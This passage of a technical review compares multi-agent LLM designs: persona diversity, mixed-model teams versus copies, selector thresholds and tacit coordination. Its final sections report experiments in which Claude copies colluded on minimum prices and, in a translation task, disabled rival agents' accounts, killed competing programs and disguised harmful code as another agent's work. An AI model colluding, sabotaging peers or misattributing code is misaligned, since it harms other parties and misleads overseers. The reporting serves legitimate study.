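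Chen and colleagues found that groups of senior personas produced more varied ideas than groups of junior personas when both had the same flat structure. They attribute the loss of variety to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Groups whose members wrote their first ideas before reading anyone else's began with the most variety, and dividing agents into small subgroups sustained more strong criticism in the later turns. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the Vendi Score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

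*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt. One gave five agents jobs (economist, psychologist, lawyer, doctor and historian), and the other gave them thinking styles (analytical, emotional, critical, analogical and practical). The agents with thinking styles also read only the two answers least like their own, instead of all four of the other agents' answers. Every team debated for two rounds, and a judge running on the same model picked one final answer. The researchers measured how much the final answers from five separate runs differed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for proposing scientific ideas from a single keyword.

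| Team of five agents | Copies of Qwen3-8B | Copies of Gemma-3-12B | Five different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 2.58 | 2.66 | 3.41 |
| Debate, identical prompts | 2.47 | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Debate, jobs | 2.58 | 2.70 | not reported |
| Debate, thinking styles and two most different answers | 3.04 | 3.51 | 3.91 |

Debate with identical prompts made the final ideas less varied, even when all five agents ran on different models (from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families). Assigning jobs restored variety only to about the level without debate. Combining thinking styles with selective reading increased variety in all three kinds of team. In a small test, people judged these teams' ideas more varied than those from ordinary debate in 35 of 40 cases.

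On this task, copies of Gemma with thinking styles and selective reading produced slightly more varied ideas than five different models that didn't debate. On a second task, solving practical problems with a few household objects, the same method scored 1.67 for copies of Qwen and 1.82 for copies of Gemma, while five different models scored 2.89 without debate. Well-designed prompts can therefore match the variety of several models on some open-ended tasks but fall well short on others.

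Nguyen and colleagues also measured how quickly agents converged within a debate. Agents with jobs started out more varied than agents with identical prompts but converged about as quickly. Thinking styles slowed convergence, and selective reading slowed it more. Thinking styles may have had an advantage over jobs partly because the researchers repeated each agent's style in every round.

### Different information, tools and subtasks

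Unlike a persona, selective reading changes what an agent knows about its peers' work. In a further test on scientific ideas, Nguyen and colleagues kept the thinking styles fixed and varied only which two answers each agent read. The final ideas scored 2.75 for variety when agents read the answers most like their own, 2.88 when the program chose at random, and 3.04 when they read the least similar ones. Quality was about the same in all three cases. Those answers still came from copies of the same model, whereas a document, a database or a test result can supply information that no copy could have produced.

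Information theory makes the difference precise. Let W be the model's weights, X the task, Y the right answer and Z a copy's output. If the designer chooses the persona without knowing the answer, then Z depends only on X, W, the persona and random draws, and none of these provides information about Y beyond what X and W already contain:

I(Z; Y | X, W) = 0

If the copy also reads a document D, the limit becomes

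I(Z; Y | X, W) ≤ I(D; Y | X, W)

and the right-hand side can be greater than zero. A persona can still help in practice, because nobody can extract everything the weights contain, and a good prompt may bring out a method the model would otherwise not use. But if the model never learned how a company's login system handles expired passwords, no persona will supply that fact, whereas the system's documentation will.

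How a document affects a vote depends on which copies have it. In the earlier example, a copy is right 32.5% of the time on hard questions. Suppose a document raises this to 95%.

| Who reads the document | Vote of five right on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 19.8% |
| One copy | 37.8% |
| All five copies | 99.9% |

When five copies of a model vote on a question, a document that helps answer it can go to one copy or to all of them. If only one copy reads the document, the other four usually outvote that copy, and the system would do much better to use the informed copy's answer alone. Giving the document to all five makes them more alike, but the vote becomes much more accurate because each copy is now likely to be right. Independence helps only by cancelling errors, and good information can remove the errors instead. If the document is wrong, all five copies will probably repeat its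 mistake.

In Anthropic's test of group decisions, described in the last section, facts held by only one copy often failed to influence the vote. Different information therefore helps only if the agents pass it on or the selector can identify the better-informed agent. The experiments on personas don't settle how much different information adds compared with a new prompt. Yang, Qu and colleagues list access to different tools as a source of variety, but their four levels change only models and personas.

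Tools work in a similar way to documents. A copy that runs the login code can see whether it still accepts an old password, and the result depends on the program, not on what the model predicts. A copy told to act as a tester but unable to run anything can only predict the result, using the same weights as the other copies.

Copies given different subtasks no longer answer the same question. Unlike a persona such as "You are a security expert", the instruction "check whether old sessions remain valid after a password change" directs a copy to a problem that the others may never consider. Three reviewers with separate instructions for correctness, security and missing tests can cover more of the code than three general reviewers. However, only one of them looks for security flaws, so voting can't catch one it misses. A second security reviewer on the same model would help little if the model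 tends to overlook that kind of flaw. A designer could give the second reviewer something different to work from, such as the output of a security scanner or a list of past break-ins.

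## When does a mixed team beat the best single model?

Adding a second model changes a team's ability as well as its variety. Researchers disagree about whether mixing models improves performance, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of baseline, the score a mixed team has to beat.

### Three baselines

Suppose a single answer from model A is right 70% of the time and one from model B 60%. Five copies of A reach 75% by voting, and five copies of B reach 63%. A mixed team of five reaches 72%.

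The mixed team's 72% is three points above the average of the two one-model teams, two points above a single answer from A, and three points below five copies of A. Five copies of A cost about the same to run as the mixed team if the two models have similar prices. A researcher could therefore report the same 72% as a gain or a loss, depending on the comparison.

The average is a reasonable baseline for a designer who doesn't know which model is better, but one who has tested both needs to compare against the best single-model team, here five copies of A. The four-level experiment in the last section found a clear gain from mixing, but mostly against an average.

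### Debates that switch models at random

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, a preprint later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, first tested debates in which all the agents used the same model. They ran five debate methods on four models and nine sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and compared each method with a single agent that used the same model and was told to think step by step. No method significantly beat the single agent in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

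They then mixed two models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Each time an agent wrote something, the program picked one of the two at random with equal probability, so an agent could write its first answer with one model and its revision with the other. This let the researchers add a second model to any debate method without changing the prompts. But the mixture varied between debates, and about one in 32 debates with six calls would use only one model by chance.

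The table gives the average accuracy on the nine sets of questions. The first method is the standard debate of Du and colleagues.

| Debate method | Only GPT-4o-mini | Only Llama 3.1 70B | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange of Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixing improved every method, with relative gains of 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two one-model debates. Compared with GPT-4o-mini debating its own copies, the mixture scored 2.4 points higher in the standard debate, 2.3 higher in Exchange of Thought and 0.3 higher in ChatEval, but 1.7 lower in AgentVerse.

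Simpler methods did about as well. A single GPT-4o-mini agent that thinks step by step averaged 77.0% on the same nine sets, slightly above the best mixed debate. On the seven sets with answers that a program can count, a vote among repeated GPT-4o-mini answers averaged 80.4%, compared with 80.0% for the best mixed debate.

This comparison is a little unfair to the debates, because the agents in the standard debate weren't told to think step by step. Adding that instruction improved both the one-model and the mixed versions, so mixed debate might do best if every method used it. The results support mixing models to improve a debate, but they don't show that a mixed debate beats the best use of GPT-4o-mini alone. Both models date from 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them.

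The improvement came mainly from questions that only one of the two one-model teams could answer. The mixed debates got many of these right. When both one-model teams failed, the mixed debate usually failed too.

### Three doctors and a supervisor

In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on case descriptions of real patients. Three "doctor" agents ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They spoke in turn, and each read the conversation so far before giving a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor agent on o4-mini commented on the lists, ended the discussion when they had settled or after 13 turns, and wrote the final list. Each comparison team had three doctors on one model and the same supervisor. All the doctors had the same prompt.

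The first two columns cover about 500 cases of rare disease, and the last two cover 165 difficult cases that medical journals published in 2024.

| Team | Rare diseases, top diagnosis right | Rare diseases, right one in top 10 | Journal cases, top diagnosis right | Journal cases, right one in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, one answer | 31.8% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemini, one answer | 37.6% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 31.5% |
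| Claude, one answer | 29.4% | 55.4% | 19.4% | 29.7% |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 32.7% | 52.3% | 35.8% | 47.9% |
| Three Gemini doctors | 36.6% | 51.9% | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| Three Claude doctors | 33.3% | 57.1% | 32.7% | 45.5% |
| One doctor on each model | 39.3% | 61.4% | 36.4% | 49.1% |

The mixed team beat every single model and every team of copies in every column. This is the strongest result in favour of mixing, but some of the margins are tiny. On the journal cases, the mixed team beat three o4-mini doctors by one case out of 165 for the top diagnosis and by two for the top five. Across the three groups of rare-disease cases, it got only about five more top diagnoses right than Gemini alone.

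The mixed team's lead is more convincing for the top 10 diagnoses on rare diseases, where it beats the best team of copies by 4.3 points. A list of ten has room for suggestions from all three doctors, so the supervisor can include the right diagnosis without knowing which one it is. Choosing the top diagnosis is harder because only one suggestion can go first.

The supervisor ran on o4-mini even in the teams of copies, so those teams were not strictly one-model systems. On the journal cases, Gemini alone was right 20.0% of the time, and three Gemini doctors with an o4-mini supervisor were right 33.9% of the time. Since o4-mini alone scored 32.1%, the supervisor may have supplied much of that improvement. Yuan and colleagues tested the supervisor's role on 40 rare-disease cases by replacing o4-mini with Gemini and then with Claude. Across the three supervisors, the mixed team put the right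 diagnosis first in 16 or 17 cases, and the best team of copies did so in 11 to 14.

The single models gave one answer each, while a team could take up to 13 turns, so their costs were not equal. The teams of copies are a fairer baseline, and some of them cost more to run than the mixed team. But discussion made some of those teams worse. Three Gemini doctors had the right rare disease in their top 10 in 51.9% of cases, compared with 56.4% for Gemini answering once. A better test of Gemini might combine lists that several copies write separately, which the experiment did not try. All three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer versions.

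### Between the worst model and the best

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed debates with the worst and best one-model debates. The debates used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for text questions and three others for questions with images. The paper tested the standard debate, an adversarial debate in which one agent must oppose the other, and DMAD, which gives each agent its own way of reasoning.

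| Debate method | Worst one-model team | Mixed team | Best one-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, standard | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Text, adversarial | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text, DMAD | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images, standard | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images, adversarial | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images, DMAD | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The mixed team beat the best one-model team once, tied once and lost four times. The win is doubtful because, in the paper's main results, a team made only of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models in the mix, averages 49.5% on the same image questions with the adversarial method, almost exactly the mixed team's score. Other entries in this table also differ from the main results by a few points, so small gaps between them mean little.

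On the image questions, the mixed teams scored much closer to the best model than to the worst, even though one of the three models was very weak. Mixing models therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad one when a designer can't test them first. A designer who can test them would usually do as well or better with copies of the best one. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their size makes them a poor guide to current flagships.

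Li, Duan and colleagues also read 100 failed debates and classified the causes. In 17% of them, a right answer appeared during the debate but the final step did not choose it. In 65%, the agents reinforced each other's mistakes.

### Votes and debates on the same budget

Another possible weakness of mixed debates is that agents on different models may do better if they never talk. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested this in September, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, using small open models from 11 companies. Each of 80 teams combined three different models and debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. For comparison, the same three models gave three separate answers each, and the nine answers were put to a vote. Every team answered 100 questions from each of four sets covering arithmetic, school mathematics, academic subjects and common sense.

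The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61) that was almost the same on a second sample of questions. Mixing did make debates better at correcting mistakes, as mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities and teams of copies overturned 42.9%. But with the same number of answers, a vote among separate answers worked at least as well as a debate.

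Methods that produce the same number of answers can use different amounts of computation. When Ferreira and colleagues compared debates among copies of the same model with votes among copies, the debates generated about as much new text but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Long debates can also fail because some models write so much reasoning that the transcript fills the context window, leaving no room for a final answer. In the comparison of copies, debate initially trailed voting by 1.84 points. After the researchers reran the affected tests with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points.

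These results compare two ways of using a mixed team, so they don't show whether the team beats copies of its best member. The closest evidence is that some teams of weak and middling models scored at least 10 points above their best member on knowledge questions, and votes improved on that member even more than debates did. But the best member gave one answer and the mixed team gave nine. Across all 23 models in the study, replacing one answer with a vote of nine copies raised accuracy by 6.9 points on academic questions and 8.0 on common sense. Some of the mixed teams' advantage therefore probably came simply from having nine answers.

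Teams with stronger members scored much higher. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, three middling models 87.0% and three weak models 75.6%, with the other combinations in between. All these teams were mixed, so variety alone can't explain the differences.

### Six drafts from one model or from six

The best-known disagreement about mixing concerns the mixture-of-agents design, in which one agent writes the final answer from several drafts. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design with six open models and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 realistic requests. A GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is a win rate, adjusted so that longer answers get no advantage. The full system scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship.

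They also tested whether using different models helped. In a simpler version with one round of drafts, they compared six drafts from six models with six drafts from Qwen1.5-110B, which wrote the final answer in both cases. The drafts from six models led to a score of 61.3% and those from Qwen alone to 56.7%, so variety appeared to help.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method called Self-MoA. It uses the same prompts but takes all six drafts from WizardLM-2-8x22B, chosen because it was the strongest of the six models on its own. Qwen1.5-110B again wrote the final answer. Self-MoA scored 65.7%, the mixed version 59.1% and WizardLM alone 53.1%.

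Most of the explanation is in Wang and colleagues' own results. They also tested each of the six models in turn as the writer of all the drafts.

| Source of the drafts | Win rate |
|---|---|
| WizardLM 8x22B | 63.8% |
| Six different models | 61.3% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 60.6% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 56.7% |
| dbrx | 55.1% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 54.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 53.3% |

The mixed drafts did better than drafts from five of the six models and worse than drafts from WizardLM. Wang and colleagues concluded that variety helps after comparing the mixture with copies of Qwen, while Li, Lin and colleagues compared the same mixture with copies of WizardLM. The two papers' results are consistent. A designer who knew which model wrote the best drafts would have chosen copies of it.

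Li, Lin and colleagues also tried three smaller models, one strong in general knowledge, one in programming and one in mathematics. They tested 13 mixtures of six drafts on a set of questions for each skill, with the general-knowledge model always writing the final answer. The best mixture for each set scored 68.9% on knowledge, 47.0% on programming and 67.6% on mathematics. When all six drafts came from the specialist in that skill instead, the scores were 69.0%, 50.8% and 68.4%. When the specialist also wrote the final answer, they were 69.0%, 52.6% and 69.8%.

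Both versions take their drafts from a different model for each kind of question. To match them, a designer would need to identify each question's type and send it to the right specialist. The system would then need three models, even if copies of a single model handled each question. When Li, Lin and colleagues combined the three kinds of question into one test, two mixtures beat Self-MoA, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points.

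In more than 200 further experiments, final scores rose with both the average quality of the drafts and their variety, but were more sensitive to quality. Mixing models usually adds variety but lowers average quality, because the other models are weaker than the best one. All the models in both papers are now at least two years old. Their abilities also differed widely, which favours copies of the best model. Models with similar overall scores but different weak points would lose less quality when mixed.

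### The selection bottleneck

Differences between models are only valuable if the system can recognise the better answer. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, calls this the selection bottleneck and expresses it as a formula. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, which is what a selector choosing at random would get. Let O be the quality that a perfect selector would get by always choosing the best answer. Then a real selector's quality, s, measures how far it gets from M to O:

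s = (Q − M) / (O − M)

where Q is the average quality of the answers it chooses. A random selector has an s of 0 and a perfect one has an s of 1. Rearranging gives

Q = M + s(O − M)

If μ is the quality of the best single model, a mixed team beats it when Q is greater than μ, which happens when s is above a threshold s*:

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

The numerator is the average quality lost by including weaker models, and the denominator is the most that good selection could add. The formula applies when M < μ < O. If the models are equally good, M equals μ and even a slightly useful selector makes the mixture worthwhile. If the second model solves almost no problems that the first one misses, O is barely above μ and the selector has to be nearly perfect.

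The second equation is always true because the first defines s. Maryanskyy does assume that a selector has about the same s for different teams, and that copies of one model give answers of nearly equal quality, so that even a perfect selector gains nothing from them. The Self-MoA results contradict the second assumption, at least for a synthesising model, because six drafts from WizardLM led to much better answers than one.

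Maryanskyy tested the idea on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing fiction. The mixed team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the comparison team had three copies of Opus. Three judge models chose the best of each team's three answers, then compared it with an answer from Opus alone. A win rate of 0.5 means the system did no better than Opus alone. The final column comes from a second evaluation by two models that took no part in choosing the answers.

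| Team and selector | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges choose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus, judges choose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed team, agents vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, one model synthesises | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The mixed team did best when judges chose its answer and had no advantage when its own members voted. That fits the formula, but the original win rate of 0.810 is too high because the judges were evaluating answers they had chosen. Independent judges found a much smaller advantage. Two judges, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, come from companies with models on the mixed team, and both clearly preferred its answers. A third judge, DeepSeek-V3, whose company made none of the agents, gave the mixed team a win rate of 0.595 and the copies of Opus 0.619.

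The result for synthesis conflicts with that of Wang and colleagues, who found that a model did much better when it wrote a new answer from six drafts than when it chose one of them. Maryanskyy's synthesiser was Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, so its rewriting may have made the strongest drafts worse. The differences in tasks and judges may also explain the conflict. Maryanskyy suggests that the selection bottleneck could also explain the disagreement over mixture of agents, but calls this a hypothesis. The choice of model for the drafts is a simpler explanation, and the original data support it.

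### A case with 200 tasks

Suppose a designer tests two models on 200 programming tasks. Model A solves 160 and model B solves 152. Both fail on 22, so at least one model solves each of the other 178. Both models solve 160 + 152 − 178 = 134 of these. Only one model solves each of the remaining 44, with A solving 26 and B solving 18.

If the system runs both models and picks an answer at random, it solves 134 + 22 = 156 tasks, four fewer than A alone. A perfect selector would solve 178. The threshold is therefore

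s* = (160 − 156) / (178 − 156) = 4 / 22 ≈ 0.18

The selector's choice matters only on the 44 tasks where one model is right and the other is wrong. If it chooses correctly on a share q of these, the system solves 134 + 44q tasks, which is more than A's 160 when q is above 26/44, or about 59%. Always choosing A gives exactly that share, so a useful selector needs information beyond which model is better on average.

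However, the designer could spend the money for B on a second copy of A. Suppose each copy fails on 40 tasks and they share 34 of these failures. Then both copies solve 154 tasks, and exactly one copy solves another 12, so at least one copy solves 166. If a selector picks the correct answer on a share q of those 12 tasks, the pair solves 154 + 12q.

| Selector right on differing tasks | A and B | Two copies of A |
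|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 156.0 | 160.0 |
| 59% | 160.0 | 161.1 |
| 62.5% | 161.5 | 161.5 |
| 80% | 169.2 | 163.6 |
| 100% | 178.0 | 166.0 |

The mixed pair beats two copies of A only if the selector is right on more than 62.5% of the tasks where its two candidates differ, assuming it is equally accurate for both pairs. In Maryanskyy's terms, the threshold for s rises from 0.18 to 0.25. With a weaker selector, A alone or two copies of it is the better choice. With a strong one, such as a thorough test suite for the code, the mixed pair can solve up to 12 more tasks than the copies. A judge model is usually less reliable than such tests, and it may favour answers like its own.

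A weaker second model quickly raises the accuracy the selector needs. If B solved only 120 tasks and both models failed on 30, A would be right on 50 of the 60 tasks that only one model solved. The selector would have to be right on more than 83% of those tasks to match A, and a perfect selector would gain only 10 tasks.

Adding a third model makes the same trade again. Suppose model C solves 140 tasks, including 6 of the 22 that A and B both fail. A perfect selector would now solve 184 tasks, but the average falls from 156 to 150.7. For the same s, the change in the number of tasks solved is

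6s − 5.3(1 − s)

This is positive only if s is above 0.47, so a selector good enough to justify adding B may be too weak to justify adding C.

A test of 200 tasks is also too small to settle close cases. If A and B were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 18 would occur about three times in ten. With a selector that is right 70% of the time, the mixed pair would solve 164.8 tasks on average and the two copies 162.4, and detecting a gain that small would take many more tasks. But 200 may be enough to show that one model is much weaker than the other or that the two fail on nearly the same tasks.

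## Do copies coordinate more easily?

A shared model may well help agents cooperate on a job split into parts, because copies tend to interpret instructions alike. But the benefit depends on whether the agents need to make the same choice or different ones.

### Matching and differing

Suppose two agents are repairing a program's login code and can't send each other messages. One writes a function that checks whether a password has expired, and the other writes code that calls it. They have to use the same name for the function, or the program won't run. Each then picks one of three remaining bugs to fix. If they don't pick different bugs, one of them wastes its effort.

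Say a model chooses among three options with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Two copies choose the same option with probability

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

If a second model has a different favourite and chooses with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it matches the first model with probability

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17

| Pair of agents | Same choice | Different choices |
|---|---|---|
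| Two copies | 66% | 34% |
| Two models with different favourites | 17% | 83% |
| Two models with the same favourite | 66% | 34% |
| Two agents choosing at random | 33% | 67% |

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which helps when they must agree without communicating but hurts when they must split up work. With three agents and three bugs, three copies pick three different bugs only 4.8% of the time, compared with 22% for agents choosing at random and 54% for three models that each favour a different bug.

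If two copies with the same prompt choose among k options with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, they match with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². This sum is smallest, at 1/k, when all options are equally likely. On average, copies therefore never do worse than random choice when they have to match, and never do better when they have to differ. A mixed pair can't match more often than two copies of whichever of its models is more consistent. A second model helps agents to differ only if its habits are different, because two models that favour the same option can collide as often as copies do.

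Instructions can solve both problems. An orchestrator can assign one bug to each agent, or each prompt can include a number that determines which bug the agent takes. A written naming convention can settle what to call the function. Shared weights therefore matter mainly for choices that the instructions leave open, and a long task usually has many of these.

### Meeting without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without communicating by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. If two strangers win a prize only by naming the same number from 1 to 100, many will say 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this too. More than 20 models answered 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam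 and Nottingham. One instruction told participants simply to pick an option, and another told them to coordinate with an unknown partner.

Their measure starts from the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If m_j of n players chose option j, this is the sum over all options of

m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1)

Multiplying by the number of options gives a score that is about 1 when choices are random. Copies of the three-option model above would score about 3 × 0.66 = 1.98. The table compares the scores of people and two model families, pooling the answers of three versions of Llama and two of Qwen, each with 70 or 72 billion parameters.

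| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People matched little more often than chance when they picked for themselves, and much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models matched almost as often when they weren't trying to coordinate, so most of the models' matching seems to come from habit. That habit would also affect tasks where agents should make different choices from one another.

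Shared habits help agents match. Aharon and colleagues report that models from one family matched substantially more often than a pool of seven models from three developers. Mixing people with GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, also made coordination harder. When told to coordinate, the mixed group scored 0.54 lower than people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham questions.

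A better prompt can partly make up for the lack of a shared model. On one question with five times of the week to choose from, people trying to coordinate mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of a possible 5. The same prompt raised the scores of the pool of seven models to at least the human level on both sets of questions.

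The models often chose the first option in the list, explaining that another language model would probably do the same. This works only if both agents see the options in the same order, which they may not in a real system. More reasoning didn't help. With the cultural prompt and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from a list of years because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, though most people would find 2000 a more obvious choice.

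### Games between copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested coordination more directly by telling each agent that the other players ran on the same model. The agents played a single round without messages. The researchers scored each pair from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

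One of the games was the stag hunt. In the version described in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), two players get 4 points each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. A player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 3. If the partner hunts the stag with probability q, hunting it earns 4q points on average and hunting hares earns 3q + 2(1 − q), so the stag is the better choice only if q is above two thirds. A model that usually chooses the stag can take this risk more safely with a copy than with a stranger.

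Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of the seven, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. Some much smaller open models also did well in games where copies gained from making the same choice. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a game about contributing to a shared benefit.

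The results were very different in the game where both players gain by choosing different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 because their copies kept choosing the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna scored close to the best possible, so copies of one model can succeed in this game. But two copies with identical prompts can't differ more often than if they chose at random, so their prompts must have differed. The researchers queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model could use these labels to choose different actions, for example by taking the first option as Player 1 and the second as Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the copies had no player number, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

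Larger groups of copies did worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents, with two actions to choose from, eight of the 11 open models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six kinds of game. With three actions, nearly all the models scored below it in nearly every kind. This may be because an agent with one partner has to predict only one choice, while an agent in a team has to predict how several teammates will divide themselves among the actions. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 out of the team games because of the cost, and these stronger models might have done better. They also tested only copies, so it is unclear whether a mixed pair would have coordinated less well.

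### Why theorists call copies twins

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

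In a 1979 paper, the philosopher David Lewis considered prisoners who think so alike that each one's choice is good evidence of what the other will do. Philosophers often describe such players as twins, and copies of a model are more alike than any human twins. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason in the same way should expect to make the same choice. He concluded that they should cooperate, because both cooperating is better for each of them than both defecting. He called this superrationality.

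Suppose a copy believes that the other copy will make the same choice with probability r, whether it cooperates or defects. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, it expects 3r points from cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) from defecting, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Lewis and others object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that defecting earns more whichever choice the other copy has made. Decision theorists still dispute whether such a correlation gives a player a reason to cooperate.

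Whichever side of this dispute is right, the correlation between copies makes them likely to choose alike, but they may choose badly. In the same set of Anthropic experiments as the hidden-profile test described earlier, copies of Claude played the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds and could message each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

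### What teams of Claude copies did

The other experiments in the same August 2026 report put copies of Claude in more realistic situations. Most of the tests used one Claude model at a time, so they can show how copies behave but not whether a mixed team would behave differently.

In several cases, the copies made the same choice when they had no reason to. In an early version of a test in which agents built a computer game together, 18 of 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) "mvp-game-loop". By the formula above, two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of having chosen the same name, although the number of possible names is practically unlimited. In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked each agent in a group to create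 something impressive. Although the agents could have messaged each other to avoid overlap, more than half built either a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

Identical choices do more damage when the agents share a limited resource. In one test, agents had to submit jobs to a system that could process only a few at a time, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Asking more often can help one agent, but not when all of them do it. People can overload a shared resource in the same way, and so can agents built on different models, so the test doesn't show how much of the problem came from sharing a model.

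Matching can also serve the agents at the expense of others. In a pricing game, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Identical costs and visible prices probably made this easy, and they would also help agents built on different models.

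The game-building test measured whether the agents could combine their work. Teams of 10 to 80 copies had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. As the teams grew, a smaller share of their proposed changes became part of the game, with steep drops for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

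Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, largely because each agent mostly worked on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined frequent work on shared files with a high rate of completed changes. Giving the agents set roles, or making one of them the chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were poor. Every team consisted of copies of one model, but copies of some models coordinated far better than copies of others, so having the same weights did not guarantee smooth teamwork.

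The benefits of coordination were clearer when the work was easy to divide. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine. The agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and sent them to a separate agent for a final decision. With Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. Independent agents on the same model, each told where to look, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million.

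However, about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The swarm's main advantage was therefore its freedom to choose where to search. Its members also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Both methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so even copies of the same model found different things when they organised their work differently.

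Copies can also work against each other. In another test, three copies each had to translate the same Python program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

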